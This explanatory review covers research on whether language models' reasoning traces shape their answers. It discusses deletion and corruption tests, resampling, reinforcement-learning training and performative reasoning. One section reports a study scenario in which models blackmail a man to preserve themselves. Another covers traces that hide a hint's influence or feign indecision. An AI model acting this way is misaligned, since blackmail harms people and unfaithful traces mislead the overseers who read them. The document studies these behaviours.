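Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, ran this test on 16 models through their public interfaces. They call the share of steps whose removal changes the answer "necessity". They also showed the model each step alone, and call the share that brings back the original answer "sufficiency". Their overall score is

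$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

If removing any one of two of the six steps changes the answer, and only one of the six is enough on its own to recover it, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. The table gives some of the results for classifying film reviews as positive or negative and for grade-school mathematics.

| Model | Reviews: necessity | Reviews: sufficiency | Mathematics: necessity | Mathematics: sufficiency |
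|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1% | 98.2% | 8.8% | 80.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 91.4% | 4.8% | 88.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 96.7% | 3.6% | 93.4% |
| Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 96.8% | 15.7% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8% | 44.3% | 91.3% | 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 1.6% | 87.5% | 1.7% |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most leading models write "decorative" steps, while models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, such as o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, depend on theirs. The first conclusion is weaker than it sounds because each test is a new request that includes the original question, so the model can solve the problem again from scratch. For example, GPT-5.4 can tell without any written steps that a review reading "very, very slow" is negative. Its low necessity shows that the steps were not useful for such an easy question, but is little evidence of whether they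 described how it reached its first answer.

The second half has a more serious problem. When shown the review and one step, o4-mini repeated its original verdict only 1.6% of the time. Random guessing between the two possible verdicts would match half the time, so something other than dependence on the steps must explain the figure. Perhaps many replies were blank or in a form the scoring program could not read, and the program counted them as changed answers. The same problem may explain why Kimi-K2.5 scored 0% on the reviews when told to answer directly. An earlier fault in the scoring program inflated Claude Opus's necessity on a news-sorting task, which fell from 73% to 3.5% after the program was fixed.

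Traces also contain repetition. In the pen example, deleting sentence 7 would remove "24", but sentence 9 would restate it. Basu and Chakraborty reply that a model with $k$ independent routes to its answer should have a necessity of at most $1/k$, so GPT-5.4's 0.1% would require an implausible thousand routes. But $1/k$ is only an upper limit. Necessity is already zero with two complete routes, because deleting any one step leaves the other route intact.

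The share of necessary steps is not always low either. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) examined the opening part of each trace that was enough for a correct answer. On one set of mathematics problems, 17–30% of the steps in that part were necessary across five models.

### Corrupting a step

Researchers can also put an error in a step instead of deleting it. Lanham and colleagues had a second model write the error, then had the first model continue from it. One question asked what share of a population owns at least four televisions if 30% own at least one and 24% of those own at least four. The correct answer is 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, the model calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the answer options. A changed answer like this shows that the model took the altered step into account.

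Ye and colleagues measure the change in the model's confidence, which can register an effect even when the answer stays the same. They corrupt one step, for instance by changing "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs", and drop all the steps after it. A model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit. Let $LD$ be the highest score of any correct token minus the highest score of any other token, divided by a constant for the typical spread of the model's scores. The measure, normalised logit difference decay (NLDD), is the percentage of this margin that the corruption removes:

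$$\text{NLDD} = \frac{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupt}}}{|LD_{\text{clean}}|} \times 100$$

NLDD is 75 if the margin falls from 4 to 1, above 100 if a wrong token overtakes the correct one, and negative if the corruption makes the model more confident of the correct answer. The constant cancels out of the formula, so only the division by the clean margin makes models comparable.

On grade-school mathematics, the average score was about 96 for both Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, and 61.5 for Gemma-2-9B. On a task about made-up categories, with steps such as "Every wumpus is a zumpus", the average was 20.6 for Llama, 84.3 for DeepSeek-Coder and −52.5 for Gemma, although all three models got at least 99% of the questions right. So models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they depend on their steps. Ye and colleagues read Gemma's negative score as a sign that its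 steps merely rationalise an answer it already has. But they also cut off everything after the corrupted step, so Gemma may just have been more confident with a shorter text.

The cut affects the other results too. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low score can mean either that the model did not rely on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. They report a "reasoning horizon" 70–85% of the way through the steps, after which steps contribute little. Their figures fit this only loosely. In mathematics the effect peaked at step 5 or 6 of 8, but on the made-up categories it peaked at the last step for two of the three models.

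Scalena and colleagues tested their commitment boundary by shifting a random 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to five in either direction. The final answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when the altered numbers came before the boundary, and in 95% when they came after it. With half the numbers altered, the figures were 27% and 72%. The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because a model with a corrupted ending could still read the intact beginning, while a model with a corrupted beginning had only the corrupted beginning to read. Heavy damage to the ending also changed 28% of answers, so the model still reads the ending, even if it does not need it.

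Text that a researcher writes into a trace may also be unlike what the model would write at that point. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Thought Branches*, using a scenario where models sometimes blackmail a man over an affair. They inserted sentences meant to discourage the blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. Sentences written by hand or taken from other traces had effects close to zero. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had produced at that point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the blackmail. A weak response to an inserted sentence is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores its own reasoning.

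### Resampling from a step onward

Resampling tests whether a sentence affects the answer, using only text the model wrote. The researcher keeps the trace through that sentence and has the model complete it, say, 100 times. She then does the same from just before the sentence, so that the model writes something else in its place. If the two sets of final answers differ, the sentence influenced the model's answer.

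Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, define the importance of sentence $S_i$ as

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

$A$ stands for the answers when the model keeps the sentence $S_i$, and $A'$ for the answers when it writes a replacement $T_i$. The condition $T_i \not\approx S_i$ excludes replacements that mean much the same as the original. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical.

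Bogdan and colleagues applied this method to 20 traces from a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, averaging 144 sentences each. Some sentences, which they call "thought anchors", had far more effect than others. These were mostly sentences that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step. Calculations, about a third of all sentences, had less effect. Forced answering gave the opposite ranking on the same traces, with calculations ranked highest.

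For example, one problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first worked towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five digits and overlooking that the first one has a leading zero. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal instead, which eventually led to the correct answer, 19. Resampling, which lets the model continue reasoning, showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. Forced answering, which makes the model answer immediately, missed the change because the model had not yet done the conversion. A plan changes the answer the model is likely to reach, and may already settle the result of the calculation that follows.

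The sample is small, and Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where a single sentence is most likely to change the result. They compared resampling with a second method, which stops later sentences from drawing on an earlier one. The two methods' estimates of which sentences affect which others matched only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20.

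Repetition is a problem here too, because a model may restate a removed sentence a little later. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the content stayed out of the whole trace, and counted how many attempts that took. In the blackmail scenario, the simpler measure had made all types of sentence look about equally important. When the content was fully removed, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as more important. Declarations of self-preservation, such as that the model's survival comes first, disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on the outcome, though a reader looking for the motive would probably have picked them out.

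Many sentences in a trace can also each have a small influence on the answer. Macar and colleagues took traces that a model had written after seeing a professor's hint but that didn't mention the hint. They then pasted increasingly long portions of these traces after the same questions, with the hint removed. Across 40 questions, the chance of the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no single decisive sentence. This agrees with Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a hint can affect the answer through a trace that never mentions it.

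### Judged and measured importance

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether the text of a trace alone is enough to identify the steps that matter. They measured a step's importance as the chance that the model reaches the same final answer after the step minus the chance just before it, estimating each from 50 completions. They counted a step as consequential if they were at least 95% sure that it changed this chance by more than ten percentage points.

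In one geometry solution, the model wrote at one step that it might have made an error in setting up the problem, and at another that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps read much alike, but the first had no effect, while the second raised the chance of the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Consequential steps were rare, at 1.8% of all steps for Qwen3-1.7B with its thinking mode off. Du and colleagues asked language models to judge which steps were consequential, and scored them on both finding those steps and not flagging others. The ceiling on this score is only around 0.6 because the measurements of importance are noisy, and the best untrained judge scored a ninth of that. Judges trained for the task reached 0.28–0.30 on traces with wrong answers, but only 0.065–0.10 on traces with right answers. Of the steps that the better-performing trained judges ranked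 in their top 0.5%, more than half were consequential when the answer was wrong, and at most 16% when it was right.

Part of the gap may arise because the consequential step in wrong solutions is often the one that states the final answer, which is an easy pattern to spot. The judges were all language models, so people might do better or worse. But a judge trained on thousands of measured steps should have an advantage over someone reading a trace for the first time, and it still did poorly on the traces that people most want to learn from.

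With thinking mode on, the share of Qwen3-1.7B's traces that had a good chance of success from the first step rose from 24% to 61%. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the model has effectively solved more of the problems before it starts writing. But the chance of success is estimated from completions that include all the reasoning the model goes on to write, so a high chance at the start shows only that the model reliably succeeds, and it may still need all of that reasoning to do so.

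For the same reason, a step can be essential to the derivation but have no measured importance. In the pen example, nearly every completion after "That leaves eight pens to pay for" would multiply eight by three, so writing "Eight times three is 24" would hardly change the chance of ending at £24, even though a reader needs that step to check the derivation.

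## How models that answer at once differ from models that reason at length

Researchers can remove one step from a trace to see how much the answer depends on it, or stop the model from writing a trace to see whether it needed one at all. Without a trace, accuracy falls by anywhere from nothing to more than 80 percentage points, depending on the task and on how the researchers stop the model from reasoning.

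A model generates its tokens one after another, so a 10,000-token trace takes roughly a thousand times as long to generate as a ten-token answer.

### Training that rewards only the answer

*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, to write long traces. The company started from a model that had learned only to predict text and gave it mathematics, coding and logic problems, without worked solutions to imitate. A program scored each attempt on accuracy and on format, which required the reasoning to be between one pair of tags and the answer between another. The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

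The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question. DeepSeek sampled 16 per question. If $r_i$ is the reward for attempt $i$ in a group of $G$, its "advantage" is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct and all 16 follow the format, each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from the question. For each attempt, the algorithm then tries to increase

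$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that generated it. The objective increases when this ratio rises for an attempt with a positive advantage or falls for one with a negative advantage. Clipping limits how much a single update can gain this way, and the last term is a small penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

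Training assigns one advantage to the whole attempt. If a trace makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training makes the mistake more likely along with the correction. In the island puzzle, the trace that reached the answer by luck would earn the same reward as the one that derived it.

During training, the accuracy of DeepSeek's model on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more common. Accuracy and length both jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Because the reward did not penalize length, training could reinforce padding in a successful attempt along with the useful check that made it succeed. Guo and colleagues say that the finished model still reasons too much about simple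 questions.

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one trace, so DeepSeek first trained R1, the version most people have used, on thousands of examples of conversational, human-sounding thinking. It also rewarded R1 for keeping each trace in one language, which slightly lowered performance. The conversational voice of R1's traces is therefore partly the developers' choice, and it is weak evidence about how the model computes.

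Developers can also reward the reasoning steps. In *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a scoring model on pairs of traces that had both reached the correct answer. Another language model had judged which trace in each pair was better reasoned. Adding the scoring model's output to the reward improved results by up to 3.9%.

### Checking, backtracking and subgoals

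In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for four behaviours in traces. They used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as making 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A model might start from the target and note that 32 is 8 times 4 (backward chaining), then try to make 8 from the other three numbers (subgoal setting). If it tries 30 − 25 − 3 and notices that this gives 2, it has checked its result (verification). If it then drops that attempt and tries 30 − 25 + 3, it has backtracked.

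"Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners" compares two models of similar size that were given the same reinforcement learning on the number game Countdown. Qwen-2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B about 30%. Before training, Qwen had often checked its work, backtracked, set subgoals and worked backward from the goal, while Llama had rarely done so. Llama caught up with Qwen when it was first trained on examples of these four behaviours. Examples with wrong solutions worked as well as examples with right ones, but placeholder text of the same length didn't help.

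So extra length was not enough, and reinforcement learning built mainly on habits the model already had. The study tested small models on one game, and GPT-4o-mini identified the behaviours from their wording. A model can stop using that wording and still search. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and tried one solution after another until one worked. The next section discusses whether a "wait" marks a real change of course.

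### Why written steps add computing power

A transformer runs its layers one after another, and each layer processes all the tokens in parallel. A model with 32 layers therefore performs 32 rounds of computation before producing its next token, whether the question is ten words long or ten thousand. That token then becomes part of the input, and the model performs another 32 rounds to produce the one after it.

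Suppose a model has to track five cups in a shell game, starting in the order A B C D E, through a list of swaps. Swapping the first and third cups gives C B A D E, swapping the third and fifth then gives C B E D A, and swapping the first and fifth gives A B E D C. A model that writes down the order after each swap only has to apply the next swap to the last order it wrote. A model that answers at once has to combine all the swaps inside its layers. It can do this in fewer rounds by combining swaps in pairs and then combining the pairs, so that 8 swaps take three rounds and 128 take seven. But longer lists still need more rounds, and the model has a fixed number of layers, so it should fail on a long enough list.

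Nobody has proved that a cleverer method is impossible. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) counts the shell game among the hardest problems of this kind and notes that the limit depends on the conjecture that two classes of problem, TC⁰ and NC¹, are different. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve however long the input is, while NC¹ allows the number of layers to grow slowly with the input's length.

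In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) analyzed how much computational power a transformer gains by generating intermediate steps before answering. The following results assume standard conjectures in complexity theory.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, such as adding two numbers |
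| In proportion to the logarithm of the input length | Little or nothing more |
| In proportion to the input length | State tracking too, such as the five cups |
| In proportion to some fixed power of the input length | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

For the second row, Merrill and Sabharwal left open the possibility of a slight gain, which *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) later ruled out. That paper also showed that a model whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length can solve some problems beyond TC⁰. By this measure an extra layer adds more computational power than an extra token, but a model can write more tokens as needed, while its number of layers is usually fixed when it is built.

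The theory describes what happens as inputs grow without limit and does not establish whether a particular model needs a trace for a particular puzzle. Kurtulush (2026) calculates in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* that a related theorem would guarantee failure for the model Qwen-2.5-7B only on prompts of about $10^{10^{34}}$ tokens.

In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how many steps small transformers could track without writing out their work. The task, similar to a shell game, was to combine a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, with 60 possible results. Models that wrote the running result after every rearrangement were always right, on sequences of up to 128. Without writing, models with two layers kept track for about 8 rearrangements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight layers for about 110. When the researchers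 replaced the finished trace with filler, accuracy fell to the 1 in 60 expected from guessing. In models that had gone through GRPO or similar training, it fell from between 71% and 80% to the same level.

Some of their other results probably have more to do with training than with depth. Four-layer models that wrote down only every second result did no better than guessing, even though combining two rearrangements should be easy for a network that can track 30. The researchers also put the task into words, as a series of rotations of an object, for the much larger Qwen3-32B. After four rotations, it named the right orientation 62% of the time with its trace and at most 3% without. But it also scored no more than 3% without a trace on two easier versions for which the theory sets no such limit, so it seems never to have learned to do this kind of task without writing out a trace.

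As He and colleagues point out, none of this requires the trace to be faithful or even readable.

### The same model with and without written steps

Kurtulush tested three models that have no built-in thinking phase. In one condition, the model had to answer directly, within 32 tokens (64 for the harder mathematics problems). In the other, it could write up to 2,048 tokens of steps. Each cell shows accuracy without steps, then with them.

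| Questions | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.1% → 91.1% | 13.8% → 73.6% | 39.9% → 93.8% |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 16.8% → 84.3% | 4.7% → 63.3% | 31.9% → 87.3% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 74.1% → 78.7% | 68.8% → 71.3% | 82.0% → 84.4% |
| School science (ARC-Challenge) | 90.5% → 90.5% | 82.2% → 85.5% | 94.5% → 95.2% |

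Writing out steps raised accuracy by 54 to 68 points in mathematics and by less than five elsewhere. As problems needed more steps, accuracy fell when models answered directly but stayed roughly level when they wrote the steps out. Kurtulush says the science questions are an imperfect comparison because the models may have seen some of them in training and remembered the answers. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) cites a benchmark with similar results, in which reasoning helps with arithmetic, algorithms, formal logic and strategic games but does little for answers to factual questions and sometimes makes them worse.

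Reasoning models lose about as much accuracy on mathematics when they can't use their traces. A study by He and colleagues let four of these models finish thinking, then replaced each trace with filler and made the model answer immediately. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and by 82 points for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME. Shuffling the trace's sentences instead changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. A shuffled trace is no longer a valid derivation, but the model can still find the sentence that states the answer.

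### 23 million logic statements

In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) of Harvard's Kempner Institute found tasks on which models did better without writing a reasoning trace. They built a dataset of over 23 million statements in propositional logic, each with a proof that it is true or false. They trained one group of existing models to write the proof before answering, and another to answer "true" or "false" at once. They trained the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

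| Kind of statement | Variety | Proofs | Which models did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any statement | Greatest | Shorter | Usually those that wrote a proof |
| Only "if … then" | Great | Shorter | Usually those that wrote a proof |
| Whether a statement appears in a list joined by "or" | Least | Longer | Those that answered at once |
| Whether a set of pigeons can each have a hole to themselves | Little | Longest | Those that answered at once, by up to 50 points |

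The title compares the first two kinds to a round loaf, broad and shallow, and the last two to a long thin one.

Direct answers did best where the proofs were longest, but this need not contradict the fixed-depth argument. "Depth" here means the number of steps in the proofs that the researchers' search procedure produced, including its dead ends. A task with long proofs can still have a short route to the answer, and a direct model that found it would not need the proof. The "or" statements require only checking whether one item appears in a list, which a transformer can do in a single pass. In the ordinary pigeonhole problem, comparing the number of pigeons with the number of holes is enough. The dataset uses a harder version, in which each pigeon can use only some of the holes, but similar shortcuts may often work there.

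On the long problems, many of the models that wrote proofs never finished. Otherwise they generally made fewer mistakes than the direct models, so the 50-point gap reflects difficulty in completing very long texts more than bad logic.

The Kempner Institute's web summary, *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), suggests that long traces dilute the information the model needs. That explanation comes from a second experiment, in which one-layer transformers judged chains such as "A implies B, B implies C". Tong and colleagues caution that a different mechanism may operate in the larger models. They also trained their models to copy fixed formal proofs, whereas a model like DeepSeek-R1 develops its own way of writing through reinforcement learning, so the result may not apply to such models.

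### Skipping the thinking block

Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, switched off thinking in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to think before it answers. They wrote "Okay, I think I have finished thinking" in its thinking block and let it continue from there. On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, the model did as well without thinking as with it, using less than a third of the tokens. On mathematics and coding, it was more accurate with thinking when each mode had one attempt and no limit on tokens.

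They then gave both modes the same token budget and made the model state its answer immediately if it ran out. With 700 tokens on problems from the AMC, another mathematics competition, the model scored 51.3% without thinking and 28.9% with it. With around 3,500 tokens, thinking was ahead again on single attempts. A budget of 700 tokens cuts off most long traces partway, so the thinking score there mainly reflects how far the model has got when its tokens run out.

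Several short attempts can also replace one long one. If $c$ of $n$ sampled answers are correct, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers drawn from them is correct is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If 4 of 16 answers are correct, one drawn at random is correct 25% of the time, and four drawn at random include a correct one about 73% of the time. The model gained more from extra attempts without thinking than with it, and because attempts can run in parallel, they add little time. Extra attempts help only if something can pick out the correct answer. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, but most questions have no equally reliable check. Short attempts also handle some tasks badly. *Let Me Think!* (2025) argues, using problems about whether two points in a network are connected, that one long chain of reasoning can be worth exponentially many short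 ones.

"Without thinking" was a much less restrictive condition in Ma and colleagues' experiments than in He and colleagues'. Ma and colleagues' model still wrote out a worked solution after the empty thinking block, and that text can serve as memory just as well as text inside the block. He and colleagues allowed no worked solution, which helps explain why their losses were so much larger. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models can also start reasoning again after being told to skip it. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) uses this tendency in training so that a model answers easy questions briefly and resumes reasoning on hard ones. Researchers therefore have to count the whole output to know how much a model wrote before its answer.

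The benefit of thinking also depends on a problem's difficulty. *AdaptThink* (2025) found that thinking brought notable gains only on challenging problems and that skipping it could be better on simple ones. Apple's researchers found three ranges of difficulty on puzzles, discussed later. A model that keeps writing can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *Beyond Model Scaling* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that extending a trace with words like "wait" helped before the model had reached a correct answer and did harm afterwards. The paper's own method, which uses outside feedback to decide when to stop, beat the reasoning model QwQ-32B by 7.19% on the 2024 AIME with traces 81% shorter. The comparison used a limit of about 8,000 tokens, which handicaps a model that normally writes more.

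Many current models have an effort setting that makes traces shorter or longer. Reasoning can't be turned off in GPT-6.2 Astra, so outsiders can see how its answers change with more or less reasoning, but not how it would answer with none. Reasoning at high effort may still be unnecessary. In forced-answering tests by Datta and colleagues, gpt-oss-20b at high effort almost never needed its trace to choose a tool.

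### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A short answer is poor evidence that a model did not reason. The developer may have hidden the trace, as OpenAI does. Or the model may have worked through several steps in a single pass, as Claude did when it identified Texas as the state containing Dallas and then named Austin as its capital. Even the smallest model in Kurtulush's tests answered 23% of the grade-school problems correctly with almost no room to write, though it may have memorized some of those answers.

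Comparing a model that answers at once with a different model that reasons at length also fails to isolate the effect of the reasoning, because the two usually differ in size, knowledge and training. Gandhi and colleagues compared two models of about the same size that had the same reinforcement learning, and one still scored twice as high as the other. Ma and colleagues included as a control Qwen-32B-Instruct, which has the same architecture as their reasoning model but no special training in long reasoning. On theorem proving, the reasoning model clearly beat the control even with its thinking block skipped. Part of a reasoning model's advantage therefore seems to come from what it learned in training, and anyone comparing the two models only in their normal modes would have credited all of it to the trace.

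To find out whether a model needs its trace, a researcher should keep the same weights and questions and change only how much the model may write. She should count every token before the answer, including any worked solution, and give both modes the same number of attempts. She also has to decide how to score unfinished answers, because counting them as wrong can make a model that ran out of tokens seem to reason badly. Testing several token budgets is better than testing one, because the ranking of Ma and colleagues' two modes reversed between 700 and 3,500 tokens.

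Even this comparison is biased, because a model trained to think at length has had little practice at answering directly and may do worse than a model trained to do so. Tong and colleagues avoided the problem by training a separate model for each format, from the same starting point and with the same statements. Their design shows which kind of training works better for a task, but not whether a model that already writes traces would have reached the same answer without them.

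## Whether hesitation and revision change the answer

Long traces contain many phrases such as "wait", "hmm" and "let me double-check". These revision markers sometimes indicate that the model has detected a problem, but they can introduce a change of answer, a check that confirms the answer, or neither.

Take the island puzzle again, in which A says of himself and B, "We are both knaves." In this trace, the revision changes the answer:

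> A says they are both knaves, so they are both knaves. Wait, then A would be telling the truth, which a knave can't do. So his statement is false, and B must be a knight.

Here the model checks its answer and keeps it:

> A is a knave and B is a knight. Wait, let me check. That makes "We are both knaves" false, as it should be if A is a knave. So the answer holds.

And here the revision marker does nothing:

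> A is a knave and B is a knight. Wait, let me think about this again. Yes, A is a knave and B is a knight.

A changed answer is easy to spot. A check that confirms the answer and a hesitation marker that does nothing are harder to tell apart by their effects, because both leave the answer unchanged. Confirming checks are still worthwhile. If a model checks ten answers and finds one mistake, nobody could have known in advance which nine checks to skip.

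### Performative reasoning

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a trace performative when the model is already confident of its answer but keeps writing as if it were still deciding. The model need not intend to deceive. They point out that rewarding correct answers gives a model no reason to say early that it has settled on an answer.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond and on MMLU-Redux, a re-checked version of MMLU whose questions mostly require recall. At each point in a trace, they predicted the model's eventual answer by using a probe, by forced answering, and by showing the text so far to a reader model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reader could reply "N/A" if the text did not yet favour an option.

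An ordinary probe that read one token's activations was right only 32% of the time on R1's MMLU traces, little better than guessing. A probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far was right 88% of the time. When the researchers trained the second kind on random labels, it did no better than chance, so it was probably reading the answer from the activations rather than solving the questions itself.

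On MMLU, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the start, while the reader model caught up later. On GPQA, all three improved more gradually. The researchers measured the difference by fitting smooth curves to the accuracy of each method over the trace and averaging the gap between their slopes:

$$|\Delta_{\text{probe}} - \Delta_{\text{reader}}|$$

If the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95% over a trace and the reader's rises steadily from 5% to 95%, the slopes are 0.15 and 0.90, and the score is their difference, 0.75. A score near zero means the two improve at about the same rate.

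| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answering against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast between easy and hard questions is sharp for R1 but much weaker for GPT-OSS, which still scores about half as high on GPQA as on MMLU. The measure also ignores a constant lead, so if the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout, the score would be zero. The probes were less accurate on GPQA (68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS) because the researchers had trained them on MMLU, but forced answering, which doesn't depend on a probe, gives similar results.

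Some of the lag comes from the reader's instructions, which are to treat a discussion of the options as neutral and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess. A model that favoured one answer from the start will therefore look performative if it goes through four options before naming its choice, although many honest explanations are laid out that way.

Some traces express hesitation that does not match the probe's confidence. When R1 answered a question about the term "New World Order", the probe's confidence in option B was over 90% before the reasoning began. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times, and the probe's confidence did not change.

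Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Smaller models trained on R1's output showed a narrower gap between probe and reader on MMLU, particularly in the first half of the trace. For the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half.

The researchers also used the probe to stop the models early. The paper's abstract gives savings of up to 80% of tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy, but no confidence threshold. The body of the paper gives different figures for R1, which are more useful because they include the threshold, and the saving depends on how confident the probe has to be. Stopping at 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on MMLU, and stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% on GPQA. Both kept 97% of the original accuracy.

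### Revision markers and confidence

If models wrote "wait" purely out of habit, they should write it about as often when they are sure of the answer as when they are not. Boppana and colleagues used the reader model to count backtracks, sudden realisations and reconsiderations in R1's MMLU traces. In 215 of 522 traces, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. These traces had 2.0 revision markers per 100 steps, and the others had 4.5. GPT-OSS used more markers overall but showed the same pattern, with 5.3 per 100 steps in high-confidence traces and 9.6 in the rest.

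Boppana and colleagues conclude that the markers are genuine when they appear, and write in their abstract that they occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. "Almost exclusively" is too strong, because confident traces still contain markers at almost half the rate of the others. The reader was also told to flag only "genuine course changes", so it probably left the idle "wait" in the island puzzle out of the count. Confident traces also probably come from easier questions, which leave less to reconsider.

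If markers express changes of belief, they should also occur close to those changes. The researchers looked for markers within ten steps of a 20% change in the probe's leading probability. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after such a shift as elsewhere, but this did not hold on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, markers come before shifts on both question sets in the paper's main text, while in its appendix reconsiderations also follow shifts on MMLU. Changing the window or the size of the shift changed the results substantially, and the researchers found no consistent local relationship.

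Individual cases can still be convincing. On a question about Python 3, R1's probe reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38, a difference between the versions came up in the trace, and the written answer and the probe's prediction changed at around the same time.

A marker's position is weak evidence of whether the answer is still open. Scalena and colleagues counted sentences with a marker in their first three words, before and after the commitment boundary. "Wait" and "but" were among the most frequent markers on both sides in all three models they tested.

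*Inherited, Not Invented* (2026) tests whether the word "Wait" itself has an effect by comparing traces after an inserted "Wait," with traces after a neutral "Next,". In a version of the open model OLMo-3 trained by reinforcement learning, "Wait," led to a changed value no more often than "Next," (a difference of −1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.5 to 2.0). But a language model judging the same kind of continuation reported revisions 15.3 percentage points more often after "Wait,".

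The program that detected changed values was too inaccurate to support the conclusion that the wording misled the judge. A second language model confirmed only 5 of 50 changes that the program had flagged, and the program missed all 19 of the judge's revisions that this model classified as real changes of value. The experiment mostly shows how much the result depends on the method of detecting a revision.

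### Reflection after a first answer

This is simpler to test in mathematics, because a program can compare the answers a model states along the way. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. They had a language model mark every line that stated a possible final answer, and called the text between two such lines a reflection. People who checked 426 of the marked answers agreed with 94% of them.

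Over 90% of reflections ended with the same answer as before, whether that answer was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Depending on the model, the text after the first answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

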